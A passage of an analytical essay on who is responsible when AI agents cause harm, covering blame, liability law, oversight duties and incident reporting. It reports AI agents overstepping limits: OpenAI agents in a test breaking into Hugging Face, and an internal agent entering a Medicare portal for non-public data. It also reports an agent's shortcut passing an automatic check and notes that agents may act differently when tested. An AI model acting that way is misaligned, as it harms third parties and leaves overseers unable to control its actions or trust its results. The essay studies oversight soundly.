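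A gap might even be welcome. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that people sometimes have to choose between options that are all seriously wrong, and that this can be a heavy burden. Suppose that during a power cut the agent can keep only one of two wards connected. If the agent chooses, no nurse or engineer has to live with having made the choice. This benefit is real but limited, because the hospital still decided how the agent should rank the wards. And if poor maintenance caused the power cut, the agent faced the choice only because somebody had been careless.

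### Tracing blame to an earlier decision

Anyone looking for someone to blame for Thursday's accident will probably look at the decision to use the agent. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* defends this approach with a case similar to the drunk driver's. A man who knows that his epilepsy could cause a seizure at the wheel drives anyway, has one, and seriously injures a cyclist. Similarly, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, even if she can't know where or when. The chapter concludes that a lack of control does not remove responsibility, but accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

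This is right about control, but it doesn't show that whoever takes a risk is responsible for the resulting harm. Suppose two hospitals buy the same agent on the same day, with the same information and precautions. It injures a patient at the first hospital and nobody at the second. If the first hospital's directors deserve more blame, it is only because they were unlucky. Philosophers call this moral luck, and they disagree about whether it should affect blame. The law often lets it, for instance by punishing a drunk driver who kills somebody more severely than one who gets home safely. But both drivers were wrong to drive. Before blaming the directors for the injury, one has to show that they were wrong to take the risk.

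It isn't necessarily wrong to use a system that people know they can't fully evaluate. A hospital can't fully evaluate a new surgeon either. Whether the risk is reasonable depends on what might go wrong, what the alternatives are and what precautions people take. Being unable to fully evaluate the agent does give the hospital a stronger reason to take precautions that work however the agent behaves, such as keeping printed allergy lists on the wards. The directors could see the need for those lists without understanding how neural networks work.

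There are then three possibilities.

- *The risk was reasonable.* The directors are not to blame for the risk or for the injury. Somebody made the decision, but nobody is culpable.
- *The risk was unreasonable, and the injury is of the kind that made it so.* The directors are to blame for taking the risk and, on the ordinary view, for the injury too.
- *The risk was unreasonable, but the injury is of some other kind.* Lawyers illustrate this with a man who hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on somebody's foot. He was reckless because the child might have shot someone, but the broken toe is not what made it reckless. He is to blame for the risk, but not in the same way for the toe.

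So knowing that they can't evaluate a system makes people culpable at most for the risk, and only if the risk was unreasonable. They are culpable for the harm itself only if it is one of the harms that made the risk unreasonable.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that a developer can be culpable for an output it did not intend or predict, as long as that category of output was a foreseeable risk. On this view, a developer that chooses a system that behaves partly at random is still culpable for choosing that range of behaviour, to a degree that depends on what it knew or should have known about the rare, bad cases.

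"A ward loses its charts" is a reasonable category of harm, but "something goes wrong" is too broad, because it is foreseeable for everything a hospital does and nobody could know from it what to guard against. A sensible test might be whether the description is specific enough that a careful person could have acted on it.

Tying blame to knowledge can also reward people for not looking. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts routinely use manufacturers' risk assessments as evidence of which hazards the manufacturers knew about. A developer that tests less will have fewer such documents. A "should have known" standard closes this loophole only for hazards that competent testing would have found.

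#### Is the real problem the risk?

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) conclude on similar grounds that there are no responsibility gaps. Either the harm is blameless, or blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real failure is a control gap, which occurs when somebody builds a machine whose risk is morally unacceptable.

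This shifts attention from finding a culprit after the accident to making the accident less likely, and that seems right. But people can apply the standard only if they can estimate the risk. The hospital can learn little from hundreds of successful restarts about a failure that happens once in ten thousand. When nobody can fully evaluate a system, people may not be able to tell whether there is a control gap until it has hurt someone.

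### Answering without fault

If the directors had taken every reasonable precaution, the patient would have no one to blame, but he might still feel that somebody owed him a serious response. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that somebody does. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if she caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Baum and colleagues apply this strict moral answerability to AI agents.

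His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to say that the death has nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of how he was driving and some assurance that he takes the child's life seriously. A passer-by who saw the accident might owe the parents kindness, but not an account or assurance of this kind.

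To explain the difference, Kiener borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when somebody fails to satisfy it. If a father can't take his children to the beach today as he should, he has a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver had a reason not to hit anyone. Now that he has hit somebody, the next best thing he can do includes answering to the family. Kiener accepts that this argument isn't conclusive, but offers it as the best explanation he can find for what the driver owes.

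David Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver's judgement was fine. He also thinks being answerable requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against the action, which the driver didn't have if he couldn't have seen the child coming. Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, reply that there are two kinds of opportunity. The driver had no chance to avoid this child, but he had many earlier chances to guard against accidents, by checking his brakes and keeping his speed down. In taking those precautions, they argue, he was already responding to the reasons against hitting anyone.

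On this account, the patient has many people to ask. For an accident with a self-driving lorry, Kiener lists the software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Baum and colleagues add that the developer's responsibility does not reduce the engineer's, so each is fully answerable for what happened.

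The engineer can explain why she trusted the agent, but she still can't tell the patient why it didn't wait. Kiener separates the two because answering for something does not require a technical explanation, but the patient may well have wanted one. Baum and colleagues also leave open who should compensate him, so he may receive a dozen sincere accounts and no money. If the engineer had no earlier opportunity to take precautions because the hospital never gave her the time or authority, whoever denied her these should answer instead.

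### Could the machine be responsible?

Christian List has tentatively defended a more radical answer, that an AI system might one day be responsible itself if it could recognise moral reasons and act on them. People already hold companies responsible, although a company has no mind apart from its members and procedures. Until an AI system qualifies, List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if somebody else had agreed to take on their liability.

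*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* objects that holding something responsible makes sense only if praise or punishment can affect it, mentally or physically. Present machines fail this test, but the chapter allows that later ones might pass. Its thought experiment is about whether a person would stop feeling pain if a scientist gradually replaced every cell in their body with a chip that does the same job. But feeling pain would not be enough for responsibility, since people don't blame a dog whose tail knocks over a vase.

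List's comparison with companies is of limited help. Punishing a company works largely because its owners lose money and its managers lose their jobs. Punishing an AI agent affects people only if somebody's money or career depends on it, and then one could hold that person responsible directly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a harder case, in which an agent keeps operating after its owner is gone and other systems have come to depend on it. Making that agent a legal person might give the authorities something to regulate. The hospital's agent has an owner and a developer, so it doesn't need to be made a legal person.

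### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often blame whoever was closest to the failure, even if that person could do little to prevent it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. By taking the blame, the person protects the machine and the company behind it.

An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the official investigation to reconstruct the last few seconds before the collision.

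| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator was looking down, allegedly at her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian but went on to misclassify her |
| 1.5 | The system first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 | The system warned the operator |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

People need about 0.2 seconds just to react, so the warning was useless. The car had also driven itself for 19 minutes without needing the operator to do anything. Investigators criticised Uber's safety culture, yet only the operator faced criminal liability.

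She is an imperfect example of a crumple zone, because she might have seen the pedestrian if she had been watching the road. But Uber was partly at fault, and she took all the criminal blame. The hospital's engineer would be a clearer case if the alarm reached her only after the second restart, because then she could have done nothing, however alert she was.

Champagne and Ryan Tonkens earlier proposed letting a person accept blame in advance for what a robot does. Someone can agree to pay or to give an account, but agreeing to be blamed doesn't make her deserve it. An engineer who needs her job also may not feel free to refuse. The proposal makes much more sense for the director who decides to buy the agent.

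#### More involvement, less clarity

Chiodo and colleagues think that trying to solve this problem by giving the person more influence creates another. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine, a program that can pause to get an answer from an outside source, and treat the person as the source. In the simplest arrangement, she can only stop the program. In another, she makes one choice at the end. In the most involved, she and the system consult each other repeatedly, with no fixed limit.

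When the system consults her repeatedly, she can notice problems early and steer the result, but it becomes harder to say afterwards who produced it. Ten yes-or-no answers can lead to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different courses of events. Each answer affects the system's next question, which in turn affects how she thinks about the problem. Chiodo and colleagues therefore describe an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability.

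The claim that the trade-off is unavoidable seems too strong. It treats predicting what a process will do as equivalent to explaining what it has done, but anyone can replay a chess game from the score sheet even though nobody could have predicted it. With a full log and a reproducible agent, an investigator could change one of the engineer's answers and see what the agent would have done next. Some uncertainty would remain because the log would not show how she would have answered different questions, so good records can reduce the trade-off but not remove it.

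### Negligence and strict liability

The patient's claim for money raises different issues from blame. Under negligence, he has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused his injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a rough test, which is that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the yearly cost of the precaution, $P$ the number of injuries a year it would prevent, and $L$ the cost of each injury. Courts seldom do the sum, and many people dislike putting a price on injuries, but it shows what happens when nobody knows $P$.

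Suppose that an injury like Thursday's costs €1 million and that each precaution below would prevent every such injury. The last column uses the earlier rule that $n$ years without a failure support a failure rate of at most about $3/n$ a year.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Worth it if it prevents more than | Years without an injury needed to show it is not worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print allergy lists every night | €30,000 | 0.03 injuries a year | 100 |
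| Have an engineer on duty all night | €300,000 | 0.3 injuries a year | 10 |
| Have a person approve every action | €3 million | 3 injuries a year | 1 |

No hospital could have enough experience with the agent to show that printing the lists was a waste of money, so failing to print them looks negligent. After one year without an injury, the hospital could reasonably argue that approving every action was not worth the cost. A court would have to guess whether the night engineer was worth the cost. Negligence therefore works better than one might expect for systems that nobody can fully evaluate, at least where the precautions are very cheap or very expensive.

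If everyone took reasonable care, the patient gets nothing under negligence, but under strict liability the defendant still has to pay. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that the choice of rule also affects how much of a risky activity people engage in. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has little reason to limit its sales. Under strict liability it pays for each of them, which gives it a reason to find out how often they happen and to stay out of places where they would be too costly.

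The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies strict liability to software, including AI systems. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software. The patient has to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider whether it can keep learning after release.

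The directive also makes the case easier to prove. If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't comply, the court will presume that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the patient has shown that it is likely. These rules apply to the developer and others who supply the product. A claim against the hospital for the way it used the agent would depend on national law, which often requires fault.

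However, a developer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Countries may remove this defence in some cases. Where it applies, strict liability may also fail to cover harm that nobody could foresee.

The outcome would again depend on how the defect is described. A narrow description is that the agent fails to wait under one rare combination of conditions, which perhaps nobody could have discovered. A broader one is that the agent can act unpredictably on servers that patients depend on, which everybody knew. The broader description seems closer to what a patient is entitled to expect, but courts have yet to decide.

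Sometimes nobody can tell which of several parties caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Workers had often breathed in asbestos at several jobs, and doctors could not tell which employer's fibres had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords held that each employer who had materially increased the risk was liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused, so an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure paid 30% of the damages. Later that year, Parliament made each such employer liable for the full amount in mesothelioma cases, so that workers did not lose out when one had gone bankrupt. A court could do something similar if an interaction between two developers' AI agents caused harm.

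Compensation would not close all four gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that a new liability rule is enough. An insurer can pay the patient without anyone explaining what happened or changing how the hospital works.

### Thursday morning again

Matthias's argument, the tracing reply and strict answerability assign responsibility for the patient's injury very differently.

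| View | The engineer | The hospital's directors | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias's argument | Not responsible, because she could not foresee or control what the agent did | Not responsible, for the same reason | Not responsible, for the same reason |
| Tracing | Not to blame, unless she ignored a warning | To blame, because losing the charts was foreseeable and printed lists were cheap | To blame only if it hid a weakness or missed one that competent testing would have found |
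| Strict answerability | Owes an account of the limits she set and the checks she made | Owe an account of why they bought the agent and kept no printed lists | Owes an account of how it built and tested the agent |

Tracing seems right about blame here, because the directors could have prevented the injury without understanding the agent any better than they did. Matthias's argument excuses them because it makes blame depend on whether they could foresee the restarts. The patient can also expect an account from all three, though the engineer's may be very short.

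The result changes if the ward did print its lists every night, but the same two restarts had silently stopped the printer and nobody could reasonably have foreseen that. Tracing then leads back to a decision that was reasonable when the directors made it, and Matthias would be right that nobody deserves blame. The patient could still demand an account from everyone listed in the table. He could also sue the developer without showing that anyone had been careless, and the developer would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

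## Whose duty is it to keep AI systems under control?

Even after the patient is paid, the agent could restart the same two servers the next morning, so somebody has to keep it under control from then on. That duty can fall on people who did nothing wrong on Thursday. The developer could retrain the agent, the hospital group could take away its permission to restart servers, and the engineer could watch it more closely. An outside evaluator could look for similar faults, and the state could require the others to act. None of this will happen if each of them waits for somebody else to act first.

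### Five grounds for the duty

There are five common reasons for giving someone such a duty: they created the risk, they are best able to control it, they profit from it, their role includes controlling it, or they hold public authority. In the hospital's case, these reasons apply to different people. Most of the reasons also come up in arguments about who should pay for climate change, where they conflict in much the same way.

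| Ground | Developer | Deployer (the hospital) | User (the engineer) | Outside evaluator | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the risk | Built the agent | Connected it to the wards | Only through her instructions | Only if its own test causes harm | Only if it runs the agent itself |
| Being best able to control it | How the agent behaves | What the agent can reach | What she can see and stop during a shift | Finding faults, but not fixing them | What every company has to do |
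| Profiting from it | Sales | Lower costs | Little or nothing | Fees | Cheaper public services |
| Holding a role | Maker of the product | Provider of care | Appointed overseer | Independent examiner | Regulator |
| Public authority | None | None, unless the law delegates some | None | None, unless the law delegates some | Yes |

Creating a risk seems to be the most basic reason for having a duty to control it, because people who expose others to danger for their own purposes can't reasonably leave strangers to contain it. But those who create a risk sometimes lose the power to control it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can't switch off other people's copies afterwards. Giving up that power doesn't end the developer's duty. The developer has to meet it in other ways, mainly by testing the model before publication and warning people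 about faults found later.

Ability can point to somebody else. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies this idea to AI and mostly favours giving the duty to developers. A developer can build in the means of understanding a system once, whereas without them every customer has to pay for its own attempts at supervision. If the developer's safeguard costs $D$ and each of $n$ customers would otherwise spend $c$, the developer is the cheaper choice when

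$$D < n \times c$$

Suppose that a readable log of the agent's actions would cost the developer €2 million, and that each hospital would otherwise spend €50,000 a year working out what the agent had done. If more than forty hospitals use the agent, the log saves more than it costs within a year. Htin gives no figures, and the comparison assumes that the developer knows how to build the safeguard. That is realistic for logs and stop buttons, but not yet for a full explanation of why a network acted as it did. The developer also can't print a ward's allergy lists, so only the hospital can take that precaution.

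Profiting from an agent is a weaker reason for having the duty to control it. The patient benefits too if the agent makes his care cheaper, but nobody thinks he should supervise it. Profit seems more relevant to who should pay for control than to who should exercise it. If the developer earns most of the money, it could reasonably help pay for an engineer on night duty.

Of the grounds for a duty, a person's role is the easiest to abuse, because an organisation can create a role and give it to anyone. When the hospital appoints the engineer as overseer, it gives her a duty she didn't have before. But she can't review 10,000 actions a day, and most philosophers accept that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it.

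That principle could also excuse people too easily. A hospital that never trained anyone to stop its agent can't plead that nobody there knows how, because it could have trained someone. Inability excuses only people who had no fair chance to learn or to get what they needed. It excuses the engineer for not reviewing everything, but not the employer who gave her the job without enough time to do it.

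The state has the authority to make competing developers take the same precautions and to order companies to reveal what they would rather keep secret. These powers matter most when companies that take precautions lose business to those that don't. But regulators usually know less about a system than its developer does, and government agencies also use AI agents. The state is therefore better suited to checking that others control AI systems than to controlling the systems itself.

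The conflicts look less serious if the duty to keep control is several duties. The developer has to build an agent that people can control. The hospital has to limit what the agent can access and give the engineer enough time and authority. The engineer has to do the part she is equipped to do. An evaluator has to report honestly on what it finds, but it usually needs the developer's permission to see the system, so it can't hold the main duty. None of these duties replaces another, so a developer that ships an agent with no working stop button can't defend itself by saying the hospital should have been watching.

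### Passing oversight on to users

Companies have an interest in giving users a larger share of the responsibility than this. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, published in July 2026 by the American research institute Data & Society, argues that they already do. It quotes OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, in which the company told users "you're always in control" because the agent would ask permission before important actions and they could interrupt it at any time.

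Passi and Singh reply that a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell when to press it. Like Sterz and colleagues, they think an overseer needs both knowledge and the power to act, but they distinguish knowing how a system works from observing what it is doing. They found that the companies building agents focus on intervention and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is much easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

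One example is Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to find the answer, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour just to read the log, and would still have to work out why the agents chose each step.

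Passi and Singh also observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team discovered the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps. The team members were specialists with time set aside for testing agents, and most users have neither their skill nor their time.

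The same fieldwork shows that users can do some oversight that a developer can't easily do for them. In another task, an agent had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. The check takes a glance and some knowledge of flies. It would miss some errors, such as one that shifts every label by one video frame, because the plot would still look plausible. Still, it seems fair to expect a biologist to make such a check, but not to read the whole log.

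Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They want deployers to secure access to logs and a right to independent review before they adopt an agent, and to decide in advance who may halt it or revoke its credentials. The hospital would put much of this into its contract with the developer.

Htin warns that when regulators require people to do a task they can't reliably perform, "they are effectively mandating a breach of duty." The overseer then becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Overseers may also hand their work to AI. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, an opinion piece by McClune (2026), cites a report that several contractors hired to grade answers for OpenAI were fired for having AI do the grading.

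### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty between developers and deployers. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, roughly its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) points out that this includes making overseers aware of the system's limits and of automation bias. Where appropriate, overseers must also be able to disregard, override or stop what the system produces.

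Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

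The deployer has to choose somebody to oversee the system, so McClune is only partly right to complain that nobody says who the human in the loop is. But the Act doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee, so a hospital could appoint a well-trained engineer with full authority and still give her only three seconds to review each action.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even then, the rules may not cover the hospital's agent, because administering a hospital's servers isn't clearly one of the listed uses. The hospital would still have the same moral reasons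 to oversee the agent.

Companies that provide general-purpose models, which other firms can build into many different products, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document each model and give those firms enough information to understand what it can and can't do. If the hospital's developer built its agent on another company's model, this information should reach the developer, though nothing guarantees it will reach the engineer.

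Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also reduce the most serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties follow the first ground most closely because they fall on whoever made the model, whatever customers later do with it.

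### Britain and the United States

British law puts more of the responsibility on the users of AI systems than on their designers. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a September 2026 press release from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, summarises the committee's finding that the laws covering AI apply mainly when somebody uses a system. Regulators can't test or block a system before its release, and developers cooperate with the government's AI Security Institute only if they choose to.

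The committee also concluded that having a human in the loop does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. According to Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, the committee wants the person who reviews an automated decision to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick points out that the person affected by the decision matters too, since a patient can't complain about an agent's mistake if nobody tells him an agent was involved.

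The committee recommended a new AI law that would give companies duties at every stage from design to use, depending on their role and the seriousness of the risk. Crick reports that the committee also wants to require developers to submit powerful models for evaluation. This would give outside evaluators a right to the access they now have to negotiate.

Not everyone who gave evidence agreed that the law needs to change. One witness says in a UK Parliament transcript that existing law assigns liability the same way whether a decision comes from AI or from an older statistical method. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, did not consider the problems AI poses for privacy "insurmountable under the current legislation". They may both be right about harm that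 existing law covers, such as an unfair decision about a benefit claim. But liability rules don't give a regulator the power to test a model before harm occurs, so their evidence doesn't address the committee's complaint about testing.

Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor wrote in *AI & Human Rights* (2026) that the committee expected the government's reply by 14 November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments.

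In the United States, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to supervise the work. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the Associated Press described it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026).

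The signatories' public promises can still create a moral duty. But a developer that refuses to sign creates the same risk as one that signs, so the duty can't depend on signing. An auditor is also in a weaker position when a company accepts it voluntarily than when the law requires it, because the company can withdraw its consent. A statute such as Illinois's audit law avoids that weakness.

### The incidents of 2026

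Most of this discussion concerns agents that one company builds and another uses. But the best-known failures of 2026 happened during the developers' own work, before there was a customer to share the duty.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI was in the best position to prevent it, since it had built the agents and was running them. But the public learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and published its account.

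According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the British Parliament's Joint Committee cites the July incident in its report as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions.

Meta attributed test failures in 2026 to its partner Irregular. An outside evaluator is normally an observer, but one that runs an agent itself also helps create the risk, and it may be best able to prevent an accident during the test. If Irregular made the mistake, it had a duty to avoid it. Meta would still be responsible too, because a developer that has a partner test its models chooses the partner and can insist on checking the arrangements before the test begins. Attributing a failure to the partner may be accurate, but to accept responsibility, the developer would also have to explain why its own checks didn't catch the problem.

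#### The Medicare portal

The records are fuller for an incident in Australia, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses the documents to reconstruct what happened next. The date OpenAI noticed the breach comes from Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

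| Date | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI noticed this while reviewing past runs | 53 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials had heard | 92 |

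OpenAI could most easily have prevented the incident. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and nobody was watching closely enough to notice what it was doing. OpenAI has since begun monitoring its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in unexpected ways. Services Australia could have helped by securing or retiring what Infobae describes as an old portal. The portal's weak security didn't give the agent permission to enter, but the agency had its own duty to protect the data.

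OpenAI also noticed first, though almost eight weeks late. It then waited thirty days before writing to a public address for reporting security problems, which the agency checked once a day. According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator Head Topics, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. OpenAI offered in the email to brief the agency's security staff, so it was not refusing to explain. But it treated the matter as a routine software fault report, when the agency needed to know that somebody else's AI agent had been inside its systems.

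In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the incident should not have happened and that the company's response had not been good enough. He thereby accepted responsibility for both the access and the delay. This had few legal consequences for OpenAI. Head Topics reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The harm seems to have been small, since neither OpenAI's review nor the government found any sign that the agent had reached personal data.

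Nearly every ground for the duty applies to OpenAI in this case. It built the agent, ran it, stood to gain from the training and was best able to watch it, and no customer or outside overseer was involved. It was therefore clear who should have kept control without settling which ground matters most. The state had not yet made that moral duty a legal one. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that Australian law let AI companies decide whether to disclose such incidents, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a law requiring disclosure.

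European rules on human oversight would probably have made little difference. They concern systems that a company has put on the market or into use. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before that point, though not testing in real-world conditions. The duties of general-purpose model providers are more relevant, because they include reporting serious incidents.

#### What Australia plans to change

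On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website. News reports disagreed about what this meant. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* said that Australia would require immediate reporting when a model goes out of control. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) also described a reporting requirement, as well as a new regulator. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation as "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the review creates no new duty and sets no starting date. The government plans to legislate in 2027, so in late 2026 it had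 made only a political commitment.

According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, the government will consider six duties for AI companies. They would have to report incidents promptly, keep safety controls in place throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, publish their safety rules and respond when standards change. The government will also consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable measures to prevent their models from doing harm. The offence would place the duty on whoever created the risk, including for agents that never reach a customer.

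A reporting rule alone would have removed only the smaller part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 48 hours of noticing, the government would have heard around 13 August, four weeks sooner. But it would still have taken OpenAI 53 days to notice, and a company that watched its agents less closely would have taken even longer. The rule therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor. OpenAI later told the government of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to the new alarms.

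## May a system be used when nobody can fully evaluate it?

Somebody has to decide whether to run a system before alarms and reporting rules apply to it. For the strongest models, they have to decide knowing only a lower bound on what the system can do.

### The case for restraint

The argument for holding back is about who has to prove what.

1. Whoever exposes other people to a risk of grave harm must show that the risk is acceptable.
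2. To show this, they need evidence that puts an upper limit on the risk.
3. Nobody has such evidence about a system that nobody can fully evaluate.
4. So nobody may use that system.

On this view, not being able to fully evaluate a system is a reason not to use it. Similarly, a builder who doesn't know how much weight a balcony can hold shouldn't invite guests onto it just because nobody has proved that it will fall.

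The burden of proof matters most when the evidence can't settle the question. Suppose that the hospital's agent saves $B$ = €1 million a year, and that its worst failure, wiping the patients' records along with the backups, would cost $L$ = €200 million. If only money mattered, the agent would be worth running as long as the yearly rate of such failures, $f$, satisfied

$$f < \frac{B}{L} = \frac{1}{200}$$

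By the earlier $3/n$ rule, the hospital would need about 600 years without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than one in 200 years. A critic would have no evidence that the rate is higher, either, so whichever side has to prove its case will lose. It seems fair to put the burden on the hospital, because it keeps most of the savings while its patients bear most of the danger without being asked.

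### The case against restraint

If applied strictly, the argument would also rule out many practices that people accept. Doctors prescribe medicines that nobody fully understands, and hospitals employ people whose minds nobody can inspect.

Waiting can also do harm. If the agent installs urgent security updates within an hour and the human administrators take three weeks, relying on the administrators exposes the hospital to a known risk for three weeks every time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. Delaying a useful system may not impose a risk in the way that using it does, but people can still die because of the delay.

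Developers have a further argument, which is that a careful company that holds back may hand the lead to a careless one. Let $c$ be the chance of a disaster if the careful company builds a very powerful system first, $k$ the chance if its rival does, and $q$ the chance that the rival gets there first. The total risk is

$$R = (1-q)\,c + q\,k$$

With $c$ at 1%, $k$ at 5% and $q$ at 20%, the total is 1.8%. Suppose a year's delay lets the careful company halve its own risk to 0.5%. If the delay also doubles the rival's chance of winning to 40%, the total rises to 2.3%. If the rival's chance rises only to 25%, the total falls to about 1.6%. The delay breaks even when the rival's chance rises to about 29%.

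Whether the argument works depends on how large the lead is, how much of it a delay would use up, and whether the company is in fact the more careful one, as every company is inclined to believe about itself. The argument is about building systems, and it doesn't justify the hospital's use of one, because a careless hospital wouldn't get a dangerous agent any sooner if this one waited a year.

### Medicines

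Doctors have used paracetamol for decades, although researchers still disagree about how it works. But before regulators approve a medicine, they require its manufacturer to show in trials how the drug affects patients. The comparison therefore supports the first premise of the argument for restraint, and counts only against people who also demand an explanation of the mechanism.

Clinical trials can replace an explanation of how a medicine works because every tablet contains the same molecule, the molecule can't recognise that it is in a trial, and human bodies change very slowly. An AI agent may behave differently when it detects a test, and its developer may replace the model after a few months. A bad reaction to a medicine also affects only the patient who has it, whereas the effects of a bad command can spread through a network.

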